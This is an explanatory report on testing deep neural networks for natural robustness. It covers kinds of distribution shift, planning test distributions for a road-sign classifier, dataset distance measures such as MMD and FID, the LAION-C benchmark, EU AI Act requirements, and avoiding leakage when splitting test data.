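# Natural Robustness Testing of Deep Neural Networks: Preparing Test Data from Many Distributions and Judging the Results

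## What natural robustness testing measures

Natural robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep its performance on inputs that differ from its training data for reasons other than an attack, such as snow on a road sign, a new camera, a different hospital, or the passing of a few years. To test for it, a developer runs the model on data from several sources, one of which matches the training data, and compares the scores, which can differ widely. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes brittleness under such changes as a significant barrier to real-world use. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

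### Training, and accuracy on held-out data

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. An image classifier takes pixels as input and outputs a score for every label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

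Training sets the network's weights. Developers collect labelled examples, such as photographs of animals with their names, and a program runs them through the network in batches. For each batch it computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes, the network gets most of the training examples right. This may be because it has memorised them and missed the patterns in them, a problem called overfitting, which Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*.

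Developers therefore hold some labelled examples back from training and measure accuracy on those. Write $D$ for the distribution of the data, meaning the pattern of how often each kind of input and label occurs in the source. Held-out accuracy then estimates

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big),$$

the chance that the network $f$ gives the right label $y$ to an input $x$ drawn from $D$. The estimate carries over to future inputs on one condition, which is that they come from $D$ too. In that case the held-out examples are a random sample of what is coming, much as a poll samples voters. If the source changes, the pollsters have been interviewing in the wrong country.

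No method can make a network robust to every possible change in its data, so someone has to specify which changes it should handle. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the photographs stay the same but everyone starts calling cats dogs and dogs cats. Nothing in the photographs could reveal this change.

MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digit images, comes from a larger collection by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced its history in *Cold Case*. The original training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees, and the original test digits, which were harder, came from 500 high-school students. MNIST's creators wanted the training and test sets to match, so they included both groups of writers in each. They also cut their test set from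 60,000 digits to 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. A small network had an error rate of 0.82% on the usual test digits and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, with error bars that barely overlap. The held-out score was therefore slightly better than the score on new digits from the same distribution, but otherwise reliable.

A network trained on one set of digits can do worse on digits from other sources, even though the task and the ten labels are the same. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain network trained only on MNIST gets 76.9% on digits from the US Postal Service, 52.7% on a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds, 39.7% on computer-made digits and 27.8% on photographed house numbers. Guessing would get about 10%.

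Data that follow the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data that follow a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

### Natural and adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast as one between an average and a worst case. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions, programmed changes such as blur or artificial fog, each with some frequency in the world. Corruption robustness is accuracy averaged over them:

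$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

For adversarial robustness the attacker picks a change $\delta$ to suit the particular network, subject only to a limit $b$ on its size, and the quantity of interest is what survives:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

A network can do well on average and terribly in the worst case, because natural changes such as fog are not chosen to make it fail. *GenCode* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes natural from adversarial robustness for models that classify computer programs. It illustrates natural robustness with code that different programmers wrote for the same function, and adversarial robustness with code whose variables an attacker has renamed to force a wrong answer.

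Researchers disagree about what counts as natural. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the word for datasets of unmodified images. They call any test that involves editing images "synthetic", so a photo with fog added by software does not count as natural. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, use a much broader definition and treat corrupted images as central to the subject. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) also takes the broad view, and reports that most audits of natural robustness are built around one framework, which applies 15 kinds of programmed corruption one at a time, at five severities each. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey of large general-purpose image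 models, has separate headings for distribution shift and for noisy or distorted inputs, but covers degraded image quality under both.

In this report, natural robustness testing covers both programmed corruptions and natural shifts, which are shifts found in data collected from the world. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to edited images often carried over little or not at all to collected ones. Gojić and colleagues point to later work that reached comparable robustness on both. That can't be assumed for a new model, so the tester reports the two results separately, because a single average would hide any difference between them.

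### Valid inputs and in-distribution inputs

Ordinary software usually checks its input and returns an error if the input makes no sense, but a classifier has no such check. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a network for animal pictures will return the name of an animal when given a picture of a car. They define a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently label from the task's list. Validity therefore depends on the task, so the car picture would be valid for a vehicle classifier. An input can be valid without being realistic, since a crudely edited photograph may look absurd but still plainly show a dog.

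Whether an input is valid and whether it follows the training distribution are separate questions, and people mix them up constantly. Four inputs to a classifier trained on MNIST show the difference:

| Input | Can a person name the digit? | Does it follow the MNIST distribution? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new digit from the same collection | Yes | Yes | Valid, ID |
| A photographed house number | Yes | No | Valid, OOD |
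| Random noise | No | No | Invalid |
| A picture of a shoe | No | No | Invalid |

Natural robustness testing measures how well a classifier trained on MNIST digits reads house numbers, compared with new MNIST digits. Images of noise or shoes have no correct label among the ten digits, so accuracy on them is meaningless. The network still labels them as digits, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a small digit classifier given random noise assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

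Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used small grey pictures of clothing and shoes as the outside data for their digit classifier. They also proved that, for a very common family of networks, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the network's confidence in some label approach 100%. Pixel values have a ceiling, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but it is still a good reason not to treat high confidence as a sign that an input is valid. How well a system detects and refuses noise or shoes is worth testing, but the result is a detection score and should not be included in the accuracy figures.

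Some published research confuses valid inputs with inputs that are likely under the training distribution. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, train a second network to estimate this likelihood and reject inputs that score too low. They argue that a classifier's accuracy is not guaranteed outside its training distribution, so failures there take up developers' time without testing what the network was supposed to do. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes recent studies that also define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training set.

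Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) object in *DistXplore* that digits in unusual handwriting are still digits, and that users will submit them after release. This objection seems decisive for natural robustness testing, because a filter that removes everything OOD removes the inputs the test is meant to cover. Dola and colleagues' argument still supports the narrower but important point that an error on an unreadable image is not the model's failure, and counting it as one does not measure robustness.

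An input can also be ID but invalid. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that people cannot recognise a non-negligible fraction of the Postal Service digits. For a network trained on those digits, these images are ID but cannot be labelled confidently. They also make the 76.9% above harder to interpret, because some of the errors may be due to the images rather than the network.

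A distribution describes a source of data rather than a single picture, so "an OOD image" is shorthand for an image from an OOD source. Drenkow and colleagues illustrate this with street signs. If the original source is a region where snow is rare, a snow-covered sign from that region is an unlikely draw from the same distribution, while signs from another country, with other symbols and another language, come from a new one. But a test set of only snow scenes has a very different mix from the training data, so it is OOD by the definition above, even though each picture in it could have come from the old source.

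### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)P(y\mid x)=P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes but the rule that links inputs to labels, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then receives cartoons of them. The same chapter describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the start-up took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. It would also have scored very well on held-out samples from the same collection.

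Label shift means that $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same as in summer. A fever is then stronger evidence of influenza. Suppose that 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If 5% of all patients have influenza, about 30% of those with a fever have it. If 30% of all patients have influenza, about 77% of those with a fever do. A tester can often imitate label shift by changing the proportions of the labels in an existing test set.

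Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$ caused by a change in what the labels mean. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a label that is correct in one state is wrong in another. (The influenza example also changes $P(y\mid x)$, but only because the proportions changed. What counts as influenza is still the same.) If the inputs look the same as before, inspecting unlabelled data will not reveal the shift, and old labels don't help. People have to relabel the data under the new meaning.

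Real distribution shifts usually combine several kinds. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes treat changes over time, environment or group as a mostly separate classification from covariate, label and concept shift. Over two years, for example, a hospital may buy a new scanner (covariate shift), admit more patients with one disease (label shift) and adopt revised diagnostic criteria (concept shift), so the same set of records contains all three.

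### The order of the work

The tester first chooses which distributions to test, since no network is robust to every change and labelled data cost money. To choose, the tester lists the changes the model is likely to face after release, and can also measure how far each candidate data source is from the training data. The tester then prepares the test data, including an in-distribution (ID) test set, which is needed to distinguish the effect of a shift from a weakness the model already had.

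People or programs then check the inputs and discard invalid ones. Testers label the remaining inputs, though the budget usually covers only some of them. An altered copy of a labelled image can keep its label if the alteration hasn't changed the correct label, for example by turning a 7 into a 1. Finally, testers score the model on each distribution and report the results for programmed corruptions in a separate column from those for collected data.

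## Choosing which distributions to test

The developer starts from a written description of where, when and how people will use the model. Engineers who build self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. The usual definition, which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) takes from SAE International, covers the operating conditions the system was designed for, including any limits on environment, region, time of day and type of road. The same kind of description works for other models. For a chest X-ray classifier, it might name three hospitals, their scanners, and adult patients only.

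Driving engineers have also published checklists of conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites two of them, the international standard ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883. A checklist helps, but it won't make the list of tests complete because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. That paper's first requirement is that the tests cover every essential scenario in the original design. Car makers often work towards this with the classification tree method. They split each aspect of the input, such as weather or road type, into a few classes and then choose which combinations to test.

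### Five kinds of change to plan for

A natural shift can come from a change in conditions, place, time, groups or class frequencies.

Conditions such as weather, lighting, and the sensor's noise and image compression change the input but not the object. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) attributes shifts that involve no attacker to the environment, data collection and user behaviour. For each of these causes, a developer can ask what will be different after release.

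A new place, such as another country or hospital, usually changes several things at once, because each site has its own equipment, procedures and population. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) mentions medical systems that may have to handle different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses, as well as patients with a second illness.

Data from a later period needs its own test, even if nothing else seems to have changed. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of time on an Android malware classifier. Its accuracy was 99.2% on apps from 2017, the year of its training data, and 96.3% on a test set in which half of the apps came from 2018. If accuracy on the 2017 half was unchanged, accuracy on the newer apps was about 93%, so the mixed test set showed only half of the drop. Mixing in a separately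 collected set of apps gave 84.5%, which implies about 70% on those apps alone.

Groups are kinds of people or objects that may be rare in the training data, such as elderly patients or an unusual model of phone. The ordinary test set may already include them, but a good overall score can hide a poor score for one group. The tester then has to sort the existing data by group and add examples where there are too few to measure the model's performance.

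Class frequencies are the cheapest to test, since under label shift the inputs for each label look the same as before. If $q(y)$ is the share of label $y$ in the new data and $a_y$ is the model's accuracy on that label, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_y q(y)\,a_y .$$

Changing the proportions of labels in a test set changes overall accuracy only if the model does better on some labels than on others. Zhang and colleagues made a digit test set with 34% zeros and 2% each of sevens, eights and nines, and a small network's accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.0%. A malware classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.8% on a test set with 80% malware.

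For each planned distribution, the developer should also write down the suspected cause of the change. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the link between inputs and labels, may come from a change in the underlying process, a change in some unmeasured factor, or a biased selection of cases. These three causes look the same in the statistics but need different remedies. Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change, so the developer should also test some combinations. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting, two cameras and two countries already make 48 combinations, so the developer has to pick those that are common or dangerous.

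### A worked example: road signs

Suppose a developer has trained a road-sign classifier on daytime photographs of German roads, all from one camera model. A car maker wants to use it in Germany and Austria, all year, by day and night, with a newer camera. The test plan might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Source of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ID set) | Same roads, camera and seasons | Held-out photographs from the original collection |
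| Weather | Snow on the sign, dense fog | Winter drives for snow; programmed fog on held-out photographs |
| Lighting | Night, low sun | Drives along the original routes at night and at dusk |
| Sensor | The newer camera | Both cameras on one car, photographing the same signs |
| Place | Austrian roads | Daytime drives in Austria with the original camera |
| Time | Faded or replaced signs | This year's photographs from the original routes |
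| Group of objects | Temporary signs at roadworks | Held-out photographs sorted by sign type, with new ones if there are too few |
| Class frequencies | More parking signs in towns | Held-out photographs, resampled to the proportions counted in a town |

Where possible, each row changes one thing. If the Austrian photographs also came from the newer camera at night, it would be unclear which change had caused a low score. Austria may also have signs that are not among the classifier's labels. Those are invalid inputs for this task, so they belong in a separate detection test.

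The plan has to fit the labelling budget. If 2,000 labels are split equally over eight rows, each row gets 250. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is then nearly four percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a ten-point drop but not a two-point one. Rows that reuse old labels, such as programmed fog, leave more of the budget for the others.

Each row also needs a pass mark before the test starts. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say a proper robustness claim names the system, the condition, the behaviour to maintain and the criterion for accepting it, such as a minimum accuracy under noise of a stated severity. But accuracy may be the wrong measure. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, where letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one, while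 a shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters.

### What developers do in practice

There is little good evidence about which distributions developers actually test. Most of it comes from small interview studies and surveys of volunteers, and none of the studies below inspected companies' test sets.

This kind of planning is easiest to find in the car industry. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who work on driving systems at nine companies. The interviewees' test plans depended on the function, the requirements, the operational design domain and the available data, so they used different scenarios for parking and motorway driving. The scenarios came from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded drives and synthetic data. Doubt about whether these scenarios were adequate was one recurring reason the interviewees had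 limited confidence in their results.

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in a model. Accuracy and closely related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than any other property, and only two answers named drift, the change of incoming data over time. Because the question covered both what practitioners test and what they should test, actual testing may be narrower than the answers suggest.

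Many developers seem to learn about shifts from failures after release. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 practitioners, 17 of whom put out-of-distribution (OOD) data among their five main problems with live models. Of the 30, 19 learned from user feedback that a model was going wrong, and 16 used monitoring tools. Respondents rated "out-of-distribution data" among the hardest terms to understand and communicate, so a reviewer who reads that a team "tested OOD" should ask which data it used.

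Failures in live use can become tests. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, ten of whom described updating their validation data after studying live failures. At one company, three people met weekly to review a queue of wrong predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. Another engineer sorted errors into groups and built a validation set for each group on which the model did badly. This is a sensible way to find distributions that nobody thought of, but it works only after the model has failed in use. Labels can also arrive late, and one engineer said feedback always took at least two weeks.

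Testing before release can miss shifts that developers did not anticipate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that earlier methods deal with sources of shift that their designers listed in advance, and proposes testing shifts as they appear in live data. A developer needs to test a planned list of shifts before release and add to it from live failures afterwards.

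Surveyed practitioners agree that test data should cover the relevant groups, edge cases and operating conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues included this among 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, which they asked 128 practitioners to rate. About 83% of the ratings for the requirements on data were favourable. But 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had under a year of experience in assessing robustness, so the survey is weak evidence about established practice.

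Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on choosing which test inputs to label. They found that 23 used the original test data, eight used corruptions, only two used natural shifts and none covered label shift.

### Checking that a test set really differs

A test set labelled "new conditions" may contain images almost the same as the training images, and a supposedly matching set may come from a different source. *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024) summarises a discussion of this problem at a 2023 meeting, where participants agreed unanimously only that practitioners must thoroughly understand how their training data compare with the population they want to serve. They thought that measuring the distance between two datasets was feasible but that interpreting it was much harder.

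One common measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two data points are, for example 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(y_i,y_j).$$

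The first and last terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the middle term is twice the average similarity between the two samples. If the samples come from the same distribution, points are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the terms nearly cancel.

As an example, we can compute the squared MMD between the samples $\{0,1\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ with the kernel $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$. Within the first sample, each point has similarity 1 to itself and $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$ to the other, so the average is about 0.803. The second sample gives the same value. Across the samples, the four similarities are about 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, which average about 0.039. The squared MMD is therefore $0.803-2(0.039)+0.803\approx1.53$. With this kernel, it is 0 for identical samples and can never exceed 2, so these samples are far apart.

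Two samples from the same distribution will give an MMD slightly above 0 by chance. To check whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the tester can pool the samples, split the pool at random many times, and compute the MMD of each split. If very few splits reach the original value, the distributions probably differ. The kernel also needs a suitable width. With the kernel above, points hundreds of units apart all have a similarity of practically 0, however the data are arranged.

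For images, distances between raw pixels mean little, because moving a sign slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. Testers therefore usually compare features, the numbers that a trained network computes from each image. In DistXplore, Wang and colleagues calculate MMD on the network's scores for the labels, before it turns them into probabilities. They also calculate it separately for each label, which is useful here too because a different mix of labels can raise the MMD even if the images for each label are unchanged.

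Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) also works on features. The usual version passes both sets of images through Inception, an image classifier, and computes the mean and covariance of each set's features. It then treats each set's features as normally distributed and measures the distance between the two distributions. FID is 0 whenever the means and covariances match, even if the sets differ in other ways, whereas MMD with the kernel above is 0 only for identical distributions, given enough data.

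An FID of 50 is hard to interpret on its own, because the value depends on the network that supplies the features and on the sample size. The tester needs a baseline, such as the FID between two random halves of the training data. Neither measure shows whether a difference matters for the task. A change of file format may produce a large distance without making any sign harder to read, and random noise is also far from photographs of signs but is not a valid test.

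### LAION-C and models trained on the web

The check has become more important as models train on larger collections of data. ImageNet-C, a well-known robustness test, applies programmed corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Blur and noise were new to a model trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs. Many recent models instead train on web collections such as LAION-400M, which holds 400 million captioned images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found images with similar defects. A good score on blurred pictures may therefore show only that the model was trained on many of them.

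LAION-C, a proposed replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six distortions that should be very rare even on the web. Each has five strengths, from almost harmless to so severe that the images are nearly impossible to classify. The benchmark has 273 pictures in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat or chair. Applying every distortion to them at every strength gives more than 130,000 images.

Li and colleagues also had to show that the distortions leave enough of the picture to recognise. They took a large model trained on web images and gave it further training on distorted pictures of the same kinds:

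| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Rebuilds the picture from bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments and colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
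| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over the picture | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The higher scores prove that the pictures still contain usable information, but not that the model recognises objects as people do. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned strategies specific to these distortions.

The LAION-C paper gives three reasons to think that LAION-C lies further from the web data than ImageNet-C does. The first is the search for similar images. The second is that models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, though this is weak evidence, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The third is FID, computed with features from a model trained on web images, which is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and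 ImageNet-C. The FID values support the ranking, but they do not show that ImageNet-C is in-distribution, because 40 is well above 0.

For comparison, 19 university students with normal vision took the same test in a dark laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for good results. Across 11,400 trials, the best of 58 models matched or beat the best person overall. The best model did much better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, and was about equal on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on distorted images. The models also made different mistakes from the people, with agreement scores between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and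 1 means errors on exactly the same images.

The main drawback of LAION-C is that its distortions are deliberately artificial. One of them, for example, builds an image out of tiny unrelated pictures, which no road camera would produce. Li and colleagues reasonably present the dataset as a stand-in for unexpected inputs, but a high score may not predict good performance in snow or at another hospital. Taori and colleagues give a reason for doubt, having found that robustness to edited images often failed to carry over to collected ones. For the road-sign classifier, LAION-C would add at most one row to the table. It also may not stay new to models for long. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, because that would ruin it as a test.

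Overlap with web data also affects test sets of unedited images, though unevenly. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The more similar a test image was to its closest match in LAION-400M, the more often a model trained on LAION classified it correctly. Yet for three collections of ordinary photographs (ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2), the closest matches in LAION were no closer than those in ImageNet's own training set. Li and colleagues cite this study and a 2024 follow-up as evidence that test sets defined by image style do overlap with LAION.

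Pictures that resemble many web images may be easier to classify, which could also explain the link between similarity and accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP on LAION after removing the images that made it more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so similarity between training and test images explains only part of CLIP's robustness.

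A developer with access to the training data can run the same nearest-match search on each planned test set. This is impossible for a commercial model whose training data are secret, and measuring FID against LAION is not a substitute. The best option is probably to collect new test images after the model's training data were gathered. The training set cannot contain these images, though it may contain close lookalikes.

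### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many uses in healthcare, hiring, education and policing. A road-sign classifier inside a car falls mostly under separate vehicle-approval rules. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to perform consistently, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers who break their obligations risk fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

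Tamponi and colleagues call these provisions vague because the Act sets no measures, test conditions or pass marks. It omits them because it covers every kind of AI system and leaves the technical detail to European standards. No single threshold could suit both X-rays and school grading. But in 2025 the only robustness standard the EU had adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, gave just a general overview of methods for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards that define shared terms, and standards for each field that list the relevant risks and suitable tests.

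Until such standards exist, a provider has to justify its own choice of distributions. A table like the one for road signs is a good start, especially if it also lists the conditions the developer left out and why. Owotogbe and colleagues include justified exclusions among the things an audit should define.

Providers now have more time for this because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

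## Preparing a test set that matches the training data

The ID set, the first row of the road-sign plan, has the same distribution as the training data. Its labels are useful because the scores on the other rows are hard to interpret without this set.

Suppose two classifiers both score 70% on night photographs, an OOD set, but on the ID photographs the first scores 72% and the second 90%. The first loses only two points at night. It is weak in general, so adding night photographs to its training data would not fix its main problem. The second classifies signs well by day but loses 20 points at night, so it probably needs night photographs.

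A large drop can also mean that the night photographs are hard for anyone, perhaps because some signs are barely legible. An ID score can't rule this out, but the tester can ask people to label both sets, or train a copy of the model on part of the night data and test it on the rest. If the copy does much better, the photographs were readable and the original model was trained on too few like them.

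The ID set also shows whether a fix has harmed ordinary performance. Suppose extra training on fog raises accuracy on foggy photographs from 60% to 75% but lowers it on ordinary photographs from 95% to 90%. If 5% of photographs are foggy, overall accuracy falls from 93.25% to 89.25%.

### Splitting the collection

The developer divides the data into training, validation and test parts before tuning anything, then uses the validation part to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. If the developer chooses them on the test set instead, they will happen to suit its examples, and the test score will be higher than the score on a fresh sample from the same source. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice.

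Related items must also stay on one side of the split. Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, took 4,160 photographs of 172 waste objects in Bangladesh, several of each object. A random split of the photographs put 155 of the 172 objects in both the training and the test set. They compared this with a split that kept every object on one side. The scores below are macro-F1, an average over the 23 classes that counts both missed items and false alarms:

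| Network | Random split | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| MobileNetV3-L, trained from scratch | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| Small custom network, trained from scratch | 96.9% | 81.4% |

The random split hid almost all of the difference between the two versions of MobileNetV3-L. Perfect or tied scores are a warning sign, and so is a large drop in scores when the tester re-splits the data by object instead of at random.

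A leaky ID set also makes the effect of a shift look too big. The custom network got 55.8% on photographs from Dhaka, another part of the country. Measured from the random split, it seems to have lost about 41 points, but measured from unseen objects it lost about 26. (These sizes are rough, because the Dhaka figure is plain accuracy on the 11 classes that both collections share.)

For medical images, all of a patient's images should usually stay in the same part of the split. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks on 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients. They split the slices once by patient and once at random, and each part had the same number of slices and mix of tumours in both splits. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was three to five points higher under the random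 split. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, so good calibration does not show that a split is free of leakage. Li and Oluwadare could not tell whether the networks scored higher because they recognised patients or because of similarities in anatomy or scanner settings.

The effect can be much larger. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an inflation of up to 41 points when pieces of one patient's tissue images fell in both the training and test sets. Splitting by date does not solve the problem, because the same patient can appear before and after the cut-off, as *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out.

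The tester decides which items to keep together based on what will be new after release. If a model will see new patients at the same three hospitals, the tester splits the data by patient and includes all three hospitals in both the training and test sets. Holding out a whole hospital is also useful, but it makes an OOD set. Frames from one video always stay together because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Photographs from one fixed camera share a background, so they stay together if the model will run on new cameras.

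For the road-sign classifier, the natural unit to hold out is a stretch of road, because a car passes the same sign many times. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined systems that draw a map of the road from a car's sensors. When the training and test locations no longer overlapped, mean average precision, a score out of 100, fell by more than 35 points on one driving dataset and 12 on another. The tester should hold out whole stretches and use only those for the night, snow and new-camera tests. Otherwise the night test will include signs that the classifier saw by day during training.

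### Duplicates that do not change the score

Copies of an image can end up in both the training and test sets by accident, and the test score may not reveal them. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited public collections of brain scans. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 official test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. They trained nine networks and scored them with and without those test images. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average when the images were removed, although removing them should have lowered it, and it barely changed for the best networks.

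The test set was still unsound. Of the 201 test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 192 had another slice from the same patient in training. The scans without tumours also came from a different source than most of the scans with them. A simple model given only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, distinguished scans with tumours from those without with 95.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the best network. A high ID score on this collection is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises tumours, even after duplicates are removed.

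Vangala and colleagues recommend running the file-properties check on any public collection, since it takes minutes. To find duplicates, they shrank every image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, correlated each test image with each training image, and flagged pairs with a correlation of 0.98 or above. A standard perceptual hash, a short code meant to be similar for similar pictures, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a clean set of chest X-rays. Medical scans of the same body part look alike, so the tester should inspect a sample of flagged pairs.

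### Class frequencies and freezing

The ID set should have the same proportions of labels as the training data. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on common signs and 70% accurate on rare ones, and rare signs make up a tenth of the training data. Its overall accuracy is 92.5% on a matching test set, but 82.5% on one with equal numbers of common and rare signs. If the ID set is balanced and the OOD set is not, this ten-point difference can hide a real loss of accuracy or create a false one. The fault is easy to recognise because overall accuracy changes while the accuracy on each label stays the same.

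Splitting by group makes this harder because groups differ in size. Jahan and colleagues sorted the objects in each class from largest to smallest, put one of the five largest in each of five parts, and then added each remaining object to the part with the fewest images of that class.

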